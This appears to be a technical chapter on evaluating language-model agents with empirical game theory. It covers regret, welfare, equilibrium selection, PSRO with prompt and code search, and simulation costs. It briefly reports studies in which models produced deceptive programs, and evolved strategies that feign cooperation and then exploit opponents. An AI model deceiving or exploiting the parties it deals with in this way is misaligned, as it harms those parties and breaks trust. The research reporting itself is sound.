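Ranking the agents by the average of each row of the table gives every opponent the same weight, including opponents that nobody sensible would use. In an invented example, three agents negotiate in pairs over how to divide 12 units of money, and each has an outside option of 3. Tough demands everything and never accepts an offer. Soft accepts any offer. Even asks for about half and walks away from a very low offer. Two Tough agents end up with 2 each, because they argue until delay has reduced their payoffs.

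| Agent | Against Tough | Against Even | Against Soft | Average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 2 | 3 | 12 | 5.67 | 3 |
| Even | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.33 | 0 |
| Soft | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.67 | 1 |

Tough has the best average only because of its payoff against Soft. But Even earns more than Soft against every opponent, so a player who could use either would never choose Soft. Without Soft, Tough earns less than Even against both remaining opponents, so the only equilibrium is for both players to use Even. Against an opponent using Even, Even earns 6, Soft 5 and Tough 3, so Tough ranks first by average payoff but last against the equilibrium strategy.

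If σ\* is the equilibrium mixture, with σ\*(t) the probability of agent t, then agent s earns u(s, σ\*) = Σ σ\*(t) u(s, t) against it, summed over all t. Its regret is the shortfall from the best agent in the table:

Regret(s) = max u(s′, σ\*) − u(s, σ\*), with the maximum over all agents s′

Jordan and colleagues proposed this regret score in their work on the supply-chain tournament. Li and Wellman compared it with the plain average payoff for 17 negotiators, in a game of up to ten rounds without discounting. A program that combined self-trained networks with look-ahead search came third by average payoff, at 6.09, but only eighth by regret, at 0.48. Another learning method, R-NaD, came sixth by average payoff, at 5.98, and third by regret, at 0.045. In a second version of the game, with discounting and a chance of sudden termination, the same four negotiators had the lowest regret, in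 the same order.

The case for regret assumes that an agent will mostly meet well-chosen opponents. Li and Wellman accept that an analyst who has reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should use a different reference. For example, a company that knows which agents its suppliers use can replace σ\* with those agents' actual shares, and it would learn more from that than from an equilibrium its suppliers don't play.

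Regret measures only what the agent itself earns. To see how its partner fares, the analyst can combine the two payoffs. Utilitarian welfare adds them, and Nash welfare multiplies them:

W_util(s) = u(s, σ\*) + u(σ\*, s)

W_Nash(s) = u(s, σ\*) · u(σ\*, s)

Here u(σ\*, s) is the equilibrium opponent's payoff against s. Some definitions of Nash welfare take the square root of the product, which doesn't change the ranking. In the invented game, Even and Soft both have a total of 12 against an Even opponent, but Even's product is 36 and Soft's is 35, because the product is larger when the same total is split more equally. Tough has a total of 6 and a product of 9.

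The product of average payoffs can still hide unfairness within single negotiations. If one agent takes everything in half of the episodes and the other takes everything in the rest, both average 6 and the product is 36, the same as if they had split the money evenly each time. Smithline and colleagues therefore also measured whether each division was envy-free, meaning that neither side valued the other's share more than its own. When the first fishing company takes the engine and the second takes the nets, neither envies the other, because the first values the engine at 6 and the nets at 4, while the second values the nets at 8 and the engine at 2.

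### Choosing one equilibrium among several

Regret depends on which equilibrium serves as the reference, and many tables have more than one. In the lake example with only two prompts, Conditional earns 10 against itself and 3 against Greedy, while Greedy earns 5 against Conditional and 4 against itself. The equilibria are all-Conditional, all-Greedy, and a mixed one in which each company uses Conditional with probability 1/6. In the mixed equilibrium, both prompts earn 25/6, or about 4.17, so neither company can gain by switching. Greedy has a regret of 5 in the all-Conditional equilibrium and 0 in the other two. Conditional has a regret of 1 in the all-Greedy equilibrium and 0 in the other two.

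Li and Wellman settle on the equilibrium with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a mixture spreads its probability:

H(σ) = −Σ σ(s) ln σ(s)

The search covers only mixtures that are equilibria, which means every agent in the mixture earns the same payoff u\* and no agent outside it would earn more. The program uses a yes-or-no variable for each agent to record whether the mixture leaves it out, and maximizes entropy under these conditions. In the lake example, the two equilibria in fixed choices have entropy 0 and the mixed one has 0.45, so the rule selects the mixed one.

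They chose the rule because a more varied mixture tests an agent against a wider range of rational opponents. An agent that does well only against one convention, such as always letting the opener keep the most valuable item, scores worse than one that can cope with several. The rule also usually gives different analysts the same reference point, although two equilibria can tie for the highest entropy. Finding the highest-entropy equilibrium is hard for large games but practical for two-player tables of modest size.

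The selected equilibrium need not be the most likely outcome. The mixture on the lake is fragile, because if the share of Conditional rises even slightly above 1/6, Conditional becomes the better choice for everyone. Reporting only that mixture would also leave out the all-Greedy equilibrium that ruins the lake. For a small table, the analyst can list all the equilibria, compute each agent's regret in every one, and check whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

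### Agents that are nearly the same

Seven prompts for one model may produce seven different negotiators, or only two, with the other five prompts duplicating their behaviour. Such duplicates can change how agents rank by average score. Adding a second copy of Even to the invented bargaining table lowers Tough's average to 5.0 and raises Even's to 5.5, which puts Even ahead of Tough although no agent has changed its behaviour. The regrets stay at 3, 0 and 1 because an opponent gets the same payoff against either copy of Even.

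Equilibrium scores lose this protection when the table has several equilibria and the analyst selects the one with the highest entropy. For example, the analyst might add to the lake game a reworded Conditional prompt that behaves identically to the original. A company that always chooses Conditional can then split its choice evenly between the two wordings, which gives an entropy of 0.69. The old mixture, with its 1/6 probability of Conditional now divided between the two wordings, has an entropy of only 0.57. The rule therefore switches to the all-Conditional equilibrium, which raises the payoff from 4.17 to 10 and the regret of Greedy from 0 to 5.

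Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, trace the fault to the entropy formula, which counts two copies of the same strategy as two different strategies. If a player has one copy of A and b copies of B, the mixture with the highest entropy puts a share of b/(1 + b) on B. Their replacement, affinity entropy, accounts for how similar the strategies are. In its simplest form, when strategies are either exact copies or wholly different, it equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's total share, where a group is all the copies of one strategy. It is therefore highest when A and B get half each, however many copies of B there are.

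Their method for Nash equilibria doesn't simply pick the one with the highest affinity entropy. It starts from a reference mixture t with maximum affinity entropy and imagines players who make errors, but fewer of them when an error is expensive. The share of strategy s satisfies

x(s) ∝ t(s) · exp(u(s, x) / τ)

where τ sets the size of the errors. At a very high τ payoffs hardly matter and the players stay at t. The method then lowers τ step by step, solves the equation again each time, and follows the solution until the errors vanish and it arrives at an equilibrium.

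On the lake, starting from half Conditional and half Greedy, Conditional earns 6.5 and Greedy 4.5, so the path leads to the all-Conditional equilibrium. If someone adds five copies of Greedy and the analyst gives each of the seven prompts an equal starting share, Greedy has 6/7 of the probability and earns 4.14, while Conditional earns 4, so the path leads to all-Greedy. Affinity entropy keeps the starting point at half and half, so the copies have no effect. The method can therefore also choose a different equilibrium from Li and Wellman's rule on a table without duplicates, as it does here.

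Liu and colleagues tested their ratings on a set of 500 prompts for comparing chatbots. In their game, one player picks a prompt, two others pick from 17 models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judges the answers. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Under Elo, a rating based on average performance, the model had fallen well down the ranking by the time 250 copies had been added, but under the new ratings it stayed first even with 500. They point out that the judge may well have favoured its own answers, but this matters little here because the test compares rankings before and after the copies were added.

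The method's guarantee holds for exact copies but not for near-copies. For near-copies, the method computes the average squared difference between two strategies' payoffs across all choices of the other players, and converts a small difference into a high similarity. Liu and colleagues found that the rankings degraded gradually in this case.

Two problems remain for language-model agents. Sampling error makes true copies look different. If each entry has an independent standard error of 0.3, the entries of two identical agents will typically differ by about 0.4. The similarity measure also compares only what the strategies earn for their own user. Two negotiators that always earn 6 would count as copies even if one leaves its partner 6 and the other leaves 3, a difference that anyone interested in welfare would want to preserve.

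*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents another rating that is unaffected by duplicates and also works for games with many players and mixed interests. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a common random draw assigns every player a strategy and no player would gain by committing to a fixed strategy before the draw. Liu and colleagues note that this approach avoids having to choose among equilibria.

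The nine agents in the bargaining study come from only five models, so some share a model and may behave alike. Bootstrapping does not reveal this, because every resample contains the same nine agents.

### What the bargaining study found

The agents were built on models available in early 2025, such as o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Smithline and colleagues expect findings about particular models to become outdated quickly, and vendors have since replaced these models several times.

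Agents that did well for themselves also tended to produce higher welfare. The OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, best combined welfare with fairness and were the hardest to exploit. Li and Wellman had seen a similar pattern in trained negotiators. In their game without discounting, the two negotiators with the lowest regret had Nash scores of about 44, compared with 6.6 for a Tough baseline. A likely reason is that neither side earns much without a deal, so an agent that finds good trades and closes them early helps both. Such an agent doesn't need to care about its partner, and the partner may not get a fair share, as *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* showed when weaker agents were exploited. That paper also found that extra computation during play did not reliably improve bargaining results, so o3-mini's lengthy reasoning before it answers may not be why it did well.

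A rigid heuristic called Tough exploited the agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and exposed weaknesses in Gemini agents, even though it is a weak strategy. The version in Li and Wellman's work never accepts an offer and always asks for as much as it can get. Its regret was 1.8 in the game without discounting and 4.5 in the game where talks could break off at any time. In the latter, a negotiator that moved at random had lower regret. A rule this crude can profit only from opponents that give in to it. Negotiations among polite language models might never have revealed that weakness, which is a good reason to include a stubborn opponent in the table.

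The best-response graph has an arrow from each agent to the agent that earns the most against it. In the invented bargaining game, the arrows go from Soft to Tough, from Tough to Even, and from Even to itself. In a symmetric game, an arrow from an agent to itself means that it is an equilibrium for both players to use that agent. Smithline and colleagues found that the arrows between vendors formed a cycle, so the best vendor's agent to use depended on which vendor's agent the opponent used. The arrows don't show how much more the best response earns than the alternatives, and the difference behind an arrow may be smaller than the sampling error. Li and Wellman account for sampling error by drawing the graph for every resample and recording how often each arrow appears.

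More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes. Accepting a deal worth less than the outside option would be one example. Yet o3-mini did very well with the barest prompt. In the table of language-model agents, it had a regret of 0.06, meaning it earned only 0.06 less against the equilibrium mixture than the best agent available. Adding the baselines to the table raised its regret to 0.84.

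The agent behaved the same way in the larger table. Adding agents to a table can raise an existing agent's regret, either because a new agent earns more against the existing mixture or because the mixture changes to one against which the existing agent does worse. The Restrained fishing prompt has no regret when it is the only prompt available, and a regret of 2 once Greedy is added. The figure of 0.06 therefore holds for a market in which everyone negotiates through one of those nine agents. A firm that can write its own program or train its own negotiator is not limited to them.

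## Adding new strategies with a language model

Adding baselines to the table raised o3-mini's regret, which reflects a general limit. An equilibrium of the table rules out profitable switches only to strategies in the table. Let S be the set of all strategies a player could use and X the subset that the analyst has simulated. An equilibrium mixture σ\* of the table satisfies u(σ\*, σ\*) ≥ u(s′, σ\*) for every s′ in X, while an equilibrium of the underlying game must satisfy this inequality for every s′ in S.

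In the fishing game, adding the Conditional prompt (C) makes mutual restraint stable. With all three prompts in the table, a company earns:

| | The other chooses R | The other chooses G | The other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that chooses R earns | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| A company that chooses G earns | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| A company that chooses C earns | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Mutual C and mutual G are both equilibria, because no prompt earns more than 10 against C or more than 4 against G. R and C earn the same against C, which creates further equilibria. Suppose both companies choose R with probability r and C otherwise. Each still earns 10, and a company that switched to G would earn 12r + 5(1 − r), or 5 + 7r. That exceeds 10 only if r is above 5/7, so restraint can be stable even when many boats would never retaliate.

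### Policy-space response oracles

An analyst can hope to think of the missing strategy or can search for it. The standard search procedure is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. "Policy" is another word for a strategy, and an oracle is any method that returns a good response to given opponents. PSRO turns the usual loop of simulating, solving and extending the table into five steps:

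1. Choose a few starting strategies and simulate every profile they form.
2. Solve the table for an equilibrium mixture.
3. For each player, hold the other players' mixture fixed and search for the strategy that earns the most against it.
4. Add the strategies found to the table and simulate the new profiles.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when no player's search finds a strategy that gains, or when the budget runs out.

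The opponents stay fixed during step 3, so the search is an ordinary optimisation problem. Lanctot and colleagues trained neural networks for it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

PSRO generalises an older method, double oracle, which assumes exact payoffs and exact best responses. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock, adds paper, then adds scissors, and stops at the mixture that plays each with probability one third. By then, the payoff table contains the whole game. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, that double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of a finite game, but in the worst case only after adding every strategy.

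In the lake example, suppose the analyst starts with R. The best response to R is G, which earns 12. The only equilibrium of the table with R and G is mutual G. Against G, G earns 4, C earns 3 and R earns 2, so no prompt does better than G and the procedure stops. The result is correct, since mutual G is an equilibrium of the three-prompt game. But C never enters the table, so the analyst never learns of the equilibrium in which both companies earn 10.

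### What the stopping test proves

A player's regret in the full game is the most it could gain by switching to any strategy in S. If a search finds a strategy that gains 0.3, the regret is at least 0.3. If the search finds nothing, the regret may still be positive, because the search could have missed a better strategy. Bighashdel and colleagues adopt the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a profile in which nobody, with the resources available, has found a strategy that a player would gain by switching to.

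A failed search is stronger evidence that no gain exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose 5% of the prompts that a language model proposes would gain against the current mixture. Ten independent proposals would all miss with a probability of about 60%, and it would take 59 to reduce that probability below 5%. A model's proposals tend to resemble one another, so the true chance of a miss is probably higher. If the model never proposes the right kind of strategy, more proposals don't help. The guarantee that PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium in finite games assumes that the search has some chance of finding a gain whenever one exists.

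Noise can make a new strategy look like an improvement when it isn't. If ten candidates are all exactly as good as the current mixture, the one with the highest measured payoff will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. The analyst should therefore replay that candidate in fresh episodes before counting its gain as real.

When a run ends because the budget has run out, the latest equilibrium may have more regret in the full game than an earlier one. Bighashdel and colleagues note that in the worst case the regret keeps rising until the final round. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, recommend judging the whole set of strategies by the profile with the least full-game regret among those the set allows. Finding that profile often takes too much computation in a large game.

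### Searching over instructions

The reinforcement learning in step 3 can take millions of simulated games. A language model can instead propose a strategy directly, most simply as a prompt. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues treat a conversation as a game in which each move is an instruction for the next message. When the players trade fruit, the instruction sets the tone to calm, assertive, submissive or "any". When they schedule a meeting, it names a day to propose, and when they debate, it selects an appeal to logic, authority or emotion. A PaLM 2 model writes the messages, and a separate model call computes the payoffs from the finished conversation.

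Their main results use a fixed list of instructions and a solver called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). At each point in the conversation, CFR adds up how much more each alternative instruction would have earned and shifts probability towards the instructions with the largest totals. The baseline is the same language model with the instruction "any". Across 200 generated games, a player who switched from the baseline to the solver's instructions gained an average of 0.106 in debates (where each side scores 0 or 1), 0.037 in scheduling and 0.038 in fruit trading. Once both players followed the solver, a further switch gained only 0.024, 0.010 and 0.009 respectively.

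Gemp and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate the solver in new games, and let two users choose between this network and the baseline. In equilibrium, the users chose the network about 76% of the time for trading fruit and 44% for scheduling meetings, so the solver's advice carried over less well to new scheduling games.

CFR can only select instructions from its list, so the researchers also ran PSRO. The language model proposes new tones, PSRO tests each one against the current mixture, and the best one joins the list. In fruit trading, the search added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". "Submissive" had the highest probability at first, but the final mixture consisted mainly of "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". The published charts show how the probabilities changed but not how much the new tones earned. The search is meant to stop when each player's best-scoring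 instruction is already in the list, but this test compares the list only with the model's own suggestions.

The names of the tones may also be misleading. A model asked to identify the tone of a fruit-trading message from its text alone was right 43% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and only 17% of the time for "submissive". Either the writer did not follow the instruction or the reader failed to recognise the tone. In both cases the payoff still measures the result of giving the instruction, but an equilibrium that favours the instruction "submissive" is poor evidence that submissive messages win trades. Errors in the payoffs matter more, because a search for high payoffs may favour messages whose payoffs the model miscalculates. The model got the sign wrong in 12% of test cases for scheduling and 2% for fruit trading.

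### Programs that play checkers

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025) do this for checkers in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*. They start with three programs that a model wrote without any information about opponents. Every pair plays 1,000 games, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. An iterative method then approximates the equilibrium of the resulting payoff table.

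A "Mixture Bot" then combines the programs by picking one before each game according to their equilibrium probabilities. The language model is given the Mixture Bot's full source code and asked to write a program that beats it. It writes several candidates, each candidate plays 1,000 games against the Mixture Bot, and the best one is added to the table.

Bachrach and colleagues ran this procedure 20 times, with five rounds in each run, using CodeLlama-7B, which was a small model even then. By the end, the three original programs had about a quarter of the equilibrium probability on average. They made up three of the eight programs, so they would have had about 37.5% if the later programs had been no better. This is evidence that the later programs improved on the original ones, which may have been very weak. No established checkers program took part, so the experiment does not show how well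 the final programs play.

The equilibrium also affects which programs survive. *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a related system for multi-player games, instead seeds new rounds with the three programs that have the highest Elo ratings. A program that beats one important rival and loses to most others would get a low rating, although an equilibrium might need it to counter that rival.

### Code-Space Response Oracles

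*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea in two ways. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can revise a program after seeing its score, and it can read a summary of the opponents in words instead of their full code, which soon becomes too long for a prompt. The paper compares three levels of effort. "Zero-shot" keeps the model's first program. "Linear refinement" sends a losing program back for up to ten revisions and stops once it at least breaks even against the mixture. AlphaEvolve, which uses the most computation, maintains several populations of programs, has the model alter the better ones, and scores every new version.

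Their first game is rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws. Playing at random is an equilibrium, but it earns nothing from a predictable opponent, so the game rewards a player who spots patterns without becoming predictable. After 20 rounds, the equilibrium mixtures faced 43 programs from past competitions, with these average results:

| Player | Average points per match | Loss to the worst opponent | Average minus worst loss |
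|---|---|---|---|
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Code, linear refinement, reads the code of the top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code, zero-shot, reads summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Code, zero-shot, no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Live agent, Gemma 3 27B | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
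| Live agent, Chinchilla 70B | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

The live agents use a language model to predict the opponent's next throw each round, then play the throw that beats it. They earned more on average than the programs, but the refined programs lost less to their worst opponent. Information about opponents made the clearest difference. Without it, zero-shot programs had a similar average but lost 614 of a possible 1,000 points to their worst opponent.

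The other differences are less certain. AlphaEvolve's worst loss has a margin of ±20.3, so its advantage over linear refinement could be chance. The refined programs in the table are among the best of 14 variants that Hennes and colleagues compared on the same 43 opponents, so their scores are probably too high. When the same method was given summaries of the top five opponents instead of their code, its final score fell from 122.1 to −44.3. The reinforcement-learning baseline is weak, since a player that throws at random would score about 0 in every column.

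The second game was 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. The opponents were a player that always calls, one that always folds, and a near-equilibrium player computed by an improved version of CFR. AlphaEvolve's programs won 49.3 points on average and lost 4.4 to the near-equilibrium player, their worst opponent. Linear refinement won 43.8 and lost 9.8, zero-shot won 40.4 and lost 19.6, and reinforcement learning won 13.3 and lost 58.4. The near-equilibrium player averaged 39.8 against the same opponents. It won 62.1 from the player that always calls, while AlphaEvolve's programs won 110.3.

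That difference comes from adapting to the opponent. The best poker program estimates from past hands how often its opponent folds, and calculates the value of a raise roughly as

value of raising = P(fold) × pot + P(call) × expected result at showdown

The first term disappears when the opponent never folds, so the program raises only with strong cards. If the opponent always folds, the value is the whole pot whatever the cards, and the program bluffs constantly.

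### Live agents and the programs that replace them

In rock-paper-scissors, a live agent calls its model 1,000 times per match, while a finished program makes no calls. A program also stays the same when the vendor updates or retires the model that wrote it, and with fixed random seeds it repeats an episode exactly. The coded strategies in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* have the same advantages.

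Anyone can also read the program. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw and weights each predictor's vote by the fifth power of its recent score. A predictor with a score of 10 therefore counts about three times as much as one with a score of 8, so the program quickly favors whichever predictors have been working. Nobody can get a comparable account of how a neural network plays from its weights.

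Readers have to check the code itself, because the comments can be wrong. The comments in the best poker program describe a "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent. The function that supposedly adapts it only assigns the player numbers, and the program chooses its action by comparing expected values. In a shorter conference version, Hennes and colleagues nevertheless list "bravery" parameters among the features found by inspecting the code, though another of their programs may have one.

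A program can adapt only in ways its code provides for. The poker program can count folds because folding is one of three actions. On the lake, the other boat's agent might write, "I'll stay off the north shore if you lend me your spare engine in May." A live agent can consider the offer, but a program that reads only catch figures will ignore it. The program could pass such messages to a language model, but then each episode would need model calls again. Hennes and colleagues also leave open whether their method works for games such as StarCraft, where a player observes far more than a few cards or throws.

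Readable programs can also change which outcomes are stable. For example, a program could restrain its boat if the rival's source code is identical to its own, and overfish otherwise. Two companies that both use this program earn 10 each. A company that switches to any other program faces an overfishing rival and earns at most 4, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even if the boats fish only once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces this idea, called program equilibrium, to a 2004 paper by Tennenholtz. With such programs, any feasible payoffs can be stable as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.

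This works only if the programs can read each other before they act. The language model reads the opponents' code while writing a program in the checkers experiment, and reads descriptions of the opponents in the poker experiment, but the programs do not read one another during play in either experiment. Companies that keep their prompts private cannot use such equilibria either. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied language models in games where the programs are open, and found that the models produced both deceptive and cooperative programs.

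### Why mixed-motive games are harder

Checkers, rock-paper-scissors and poker are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. The players also don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, point out that both properties can fail in games with more players or mixed motives. For example, if one fishing company plays C, expecting mutual C, and the other plays G, expecting mutual G, the first earns 3 and would do better with G.

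Best-response search can also miss cooperative strategies. G earns 2 more than C against R and 1 more than C against G, so C is not a best response to any mixture of the two. To try to avoid overfitting to one equilibrium, Lanctot and colleagues have the search respond to a mixture that gives every strategy in the table at least a small probability. That would not help here, because C is the best choice only when the rival is likely enough to use C too. An analyst has to test candidates against copies of themselves to discover C's value.

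*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) do this for social dilemmas that unfold over many steps. A language model writes one program, every agent in the group runs it, and the model revises it using the average payoff and several measures of how the group fared. The program can still assign the agents different jobs, such as cleaning and gathering, because it receives each agent's number. But a good result among copies does not establish an equilibrium, since R does as well among copies of itself as C does. A candidate should therefore also be rejected if a search finds a strategy that profits against it.

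Searching for profitable strategies can also find ones that exploit cooperators. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* describes models that repeatedly revised Python strategies against a "Hall of Fame" of opponents. Some of the resulting strategies cooperated robustly and outperformed standard algorithms based on reciprocity. Others lured opponents by appearing cooperative and then exploited them.

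The choice of solution also matters more. For the fruit-trading tones, Gemp and colleagues also computed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over no deal. It selected "calm", whereas the equilibrium favoured "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". They suggest that both traders may do better if both stay calm, although each has a reason to haggle more aggressively.

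Marris, Muller and colleagues propose correlated equilibria, in which a trusted device privately recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Their example is a crossing where two drivers either go or wait. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/11, so both wait 83% of the time and they crash 0.8% of the time. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go avoids both outcomes. Their version of PSRO provably converges to such an equilibrium, but the players still need a shared device and an agreement on how it chooses, and rival fishing companies may have neither.

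Without such a device, the outcome of PSRO can depend on the starting strategy. On the lake, a search that starts with R or G ends at mutual G, while one that starts with C stops immediately at mutual C because no prompt earns more than 10 against C. In a mixed-motive game, it is therefore worth running the search from several starting strategies, including at least one that cooperates and retaliates, and reporting every equilibrium it reaches.

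## What each simulated episode costs and how the cost is reduced

Every strategy that a search adds to the table brings new profiles to simulate. If all players move once per round and each move takes one model call, a full table costs

cost = profiles × episodes per profile × rounds × players × cost per call

When the players are interchangeable, a profile is defined by how many of them use each strategy, so n players and m strategies give C(n + m − 1, n) profiles. With six strategies, there are 21 profiles for two players, 252 for five and 3,003 for ten. If every player has a different role, there are mⁿ profiles, or 7,776 for five players with six strategies each.

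Large studies therefore rarely fill in a full table. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* used at least 30 models, so a full table for groups of ten agents would have more than 600 million profiles. The study ran a little over 5,000 games, varying capability, group size and competition one at a time.

### A worked budget

Suppose an analyst compares six prompts, runs 40 episodes of 50 rounds for each profile, and uses a model that charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) An average call has 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, so it costs 1 cent for input and half a cent for output. With two players, the table takes 21 × 40 × 50 × 2 = 84,000 calls and costs $1,260. With five players, it takes 252 × 40 × 50 × 5 = 2.52 million calls and costs $37,800.

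The prices are round figures for a mid-priced model, and many models cost less. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a study of pricing agents, lists September 2026 prices for the cheapest models of four vendors, and *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, lists those of GPT-5.6 Luna. At some of these prices, the same two tables would cost:

| Model and price per million tokens (input / output) | Two players | Five players |
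|---|---|---|
| Assumed model, $2 / $10 | $1,260 | $37,800 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, $1 / $5 | $630 | $18,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.20 / $1.20 | $134 | $4,032 |
| GPT-5 nano, $0.05 / $0.40 | $38 | $1,134 |

The budget is too low for agents that reason at length before they move, because vendors usually bill reasoning as output. With 3,000 output tokens per call instead of 500, the costs in the first row would rise to $3,360 and $100,800. Five players also produce more moves and messages per round than two, so their prompts would probably be longer than 5,000 tokens.

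### Why long episodes cost more per round

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to send the history again before every move. If the fixed instructions take f tokens and each round adds h tokens to the history, one player's input over T rounds is

input tokens = T·f + h·T(T − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. With 1,080 tokens of instructions and 160 new tokens per round, the first call has 1,080 input tokens and the fiftieth has 8,920. The average is 5,000, so an episode of 50 rounds needs 250,000 input tokens. An episode of 100 rounds needs 900,000, or 3.6 times as many.

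Lee limits this growth by showing each agent only the last 20 rounds, plus a plan and an insight, each at most 40 words, that the agent wrote in the previous round. The input per call stops growing after round 20, but limiting the history also changes the strategy.

Vendors offer a discount on input text they have stored from an earlier call, which lowers the cost without changing the strategy. GPT-5.6 Luna's price for this cached input is a tenth of the normal rate, with a 25% surcharge for storing the text. In the 50-round example, only 8,920 of each player's 250,000 input tokens are new, so the discount would cut the input cost by about 86%. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same terms would reduce the cost of the two-player table from $1,260 to about $540. These caches generally work only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same. A scaffold that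 deletes the oldest round before each call changes the text near the beginning and loses much of the discount.

*Ask WhAI* (2025), in which agents with assigned roles discuss a case and its medical records, uses another kind of cache. It stores the model's replies and returns the stored reply whenever the same prompt recurs. This is useful for repeating a run exactly, but it would ruin a payoff estimate, because 40 episodes that start from the same prompts and take every reply from the cache would be copies of a single episode.

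### What published simulations cost

Several other multi-agent studies report their costs. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a population of agents with different moral outlooks evolves over many steps. The agents in *AlphaLab* (2026) carry out research campaigns on optimisation problems, and those in *RestoreBench* (2026) try to repair power-grid calculations that have failed to reach a solution. *APS* (2026) simulates very large populations. None of these studies builds a payoff table, but they show what long interactions between language-model agents cost:

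| Study | Size | API cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask WhAI*, one run of 15 encounters | 180–200 calls, 381,000–570,000 tokens | $0.69–$1.03 |
| *Why Are We Moral?*, one full run | about 55 million tokens | about $38 |
| *AlphaLab*, one campaign with GPT-5.2 | 2,892 calls, 85 million tokens | about $150 |
| *RestoreBench*, whole benchmark | 1,932 episodes | $978 |
| *APS*, one run with 10,000 agents | 80,000 calls | $6.12 |

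A call in the *AlphaLab* campaign cost about 5 cents, nearly 700 times as much as a call in the *APS* run. *APS* used GLM-4.7-flash, which costs $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. The *AlphaLab* calls averaged about 29,000 input tokens and 340 output tokens, so most of the cost was for input. Later experiments in a campaign cost more than early ones because the agents' records had grown. *Why Are We Moral?* also reports a rising cost per step.

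Time is less of an obstacle because episodes can run in parallel, although the rounds within each one must run in order. The 80,000 calls in *APS* took about an hour and a half. At that rate, the two-player table would take about as long, and the five-player table would take about two days.

Lee's study is the closest in form to a payoff table. It covers 11 combinations of four models in a four-firm market and runs each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, which takes 176,000 calls. The agents' replies averaged between 73 and 112 tokens, depending on the model. At list prices, the output costs about $36, excluding input. Most research groups can therefore afford studies with short replies and cheap models, at least when the studies cover only a few profiles.

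### How many episodes a profile needs

The standard error of an average payoff is σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of payoffs across episodes and k is the number of episodes. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many episodes. If σ is 3, 40 episodes give a standard error of 0.47 and 160 episodes give 0.24.

An equilibrium depends on differences between payoffs, and the difference between two independent averages has a larger standard error, √(2σ²/k). For a gap d to be at least two standard errors wide, the analyst needs

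k ≥ 8σ²/d²

With σ = 3, a gap of 2 takes 18 episodes per profile and a gap of 1 takes 72. A gap of 0.1, like the smallest one in the auction with three bidding fractions, takes 7,200, which would raise the cost of the two-player table from $1,260 to $226,800. On the lake, 40 episodes would be enough to establish that Greedy beats Restrained by 2, but not that Greedy beats Conditional by 1 against a greedy rival.

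Extra rounds are a poor substitute for extra episodes, because rounds within an episode resemble each other. Lee divided runs into segments of 50 rounds and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 between segments of the same run. At a correlation of 0.75, four segments of one run contain as much information about the average as 1.2 independent runs. Lee therefore treats the run as the unit of observation and bases every test on 20 runs per market rather than thousands of prices. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) similarly bases its inference on paired games rather than its 1,644 model calls.

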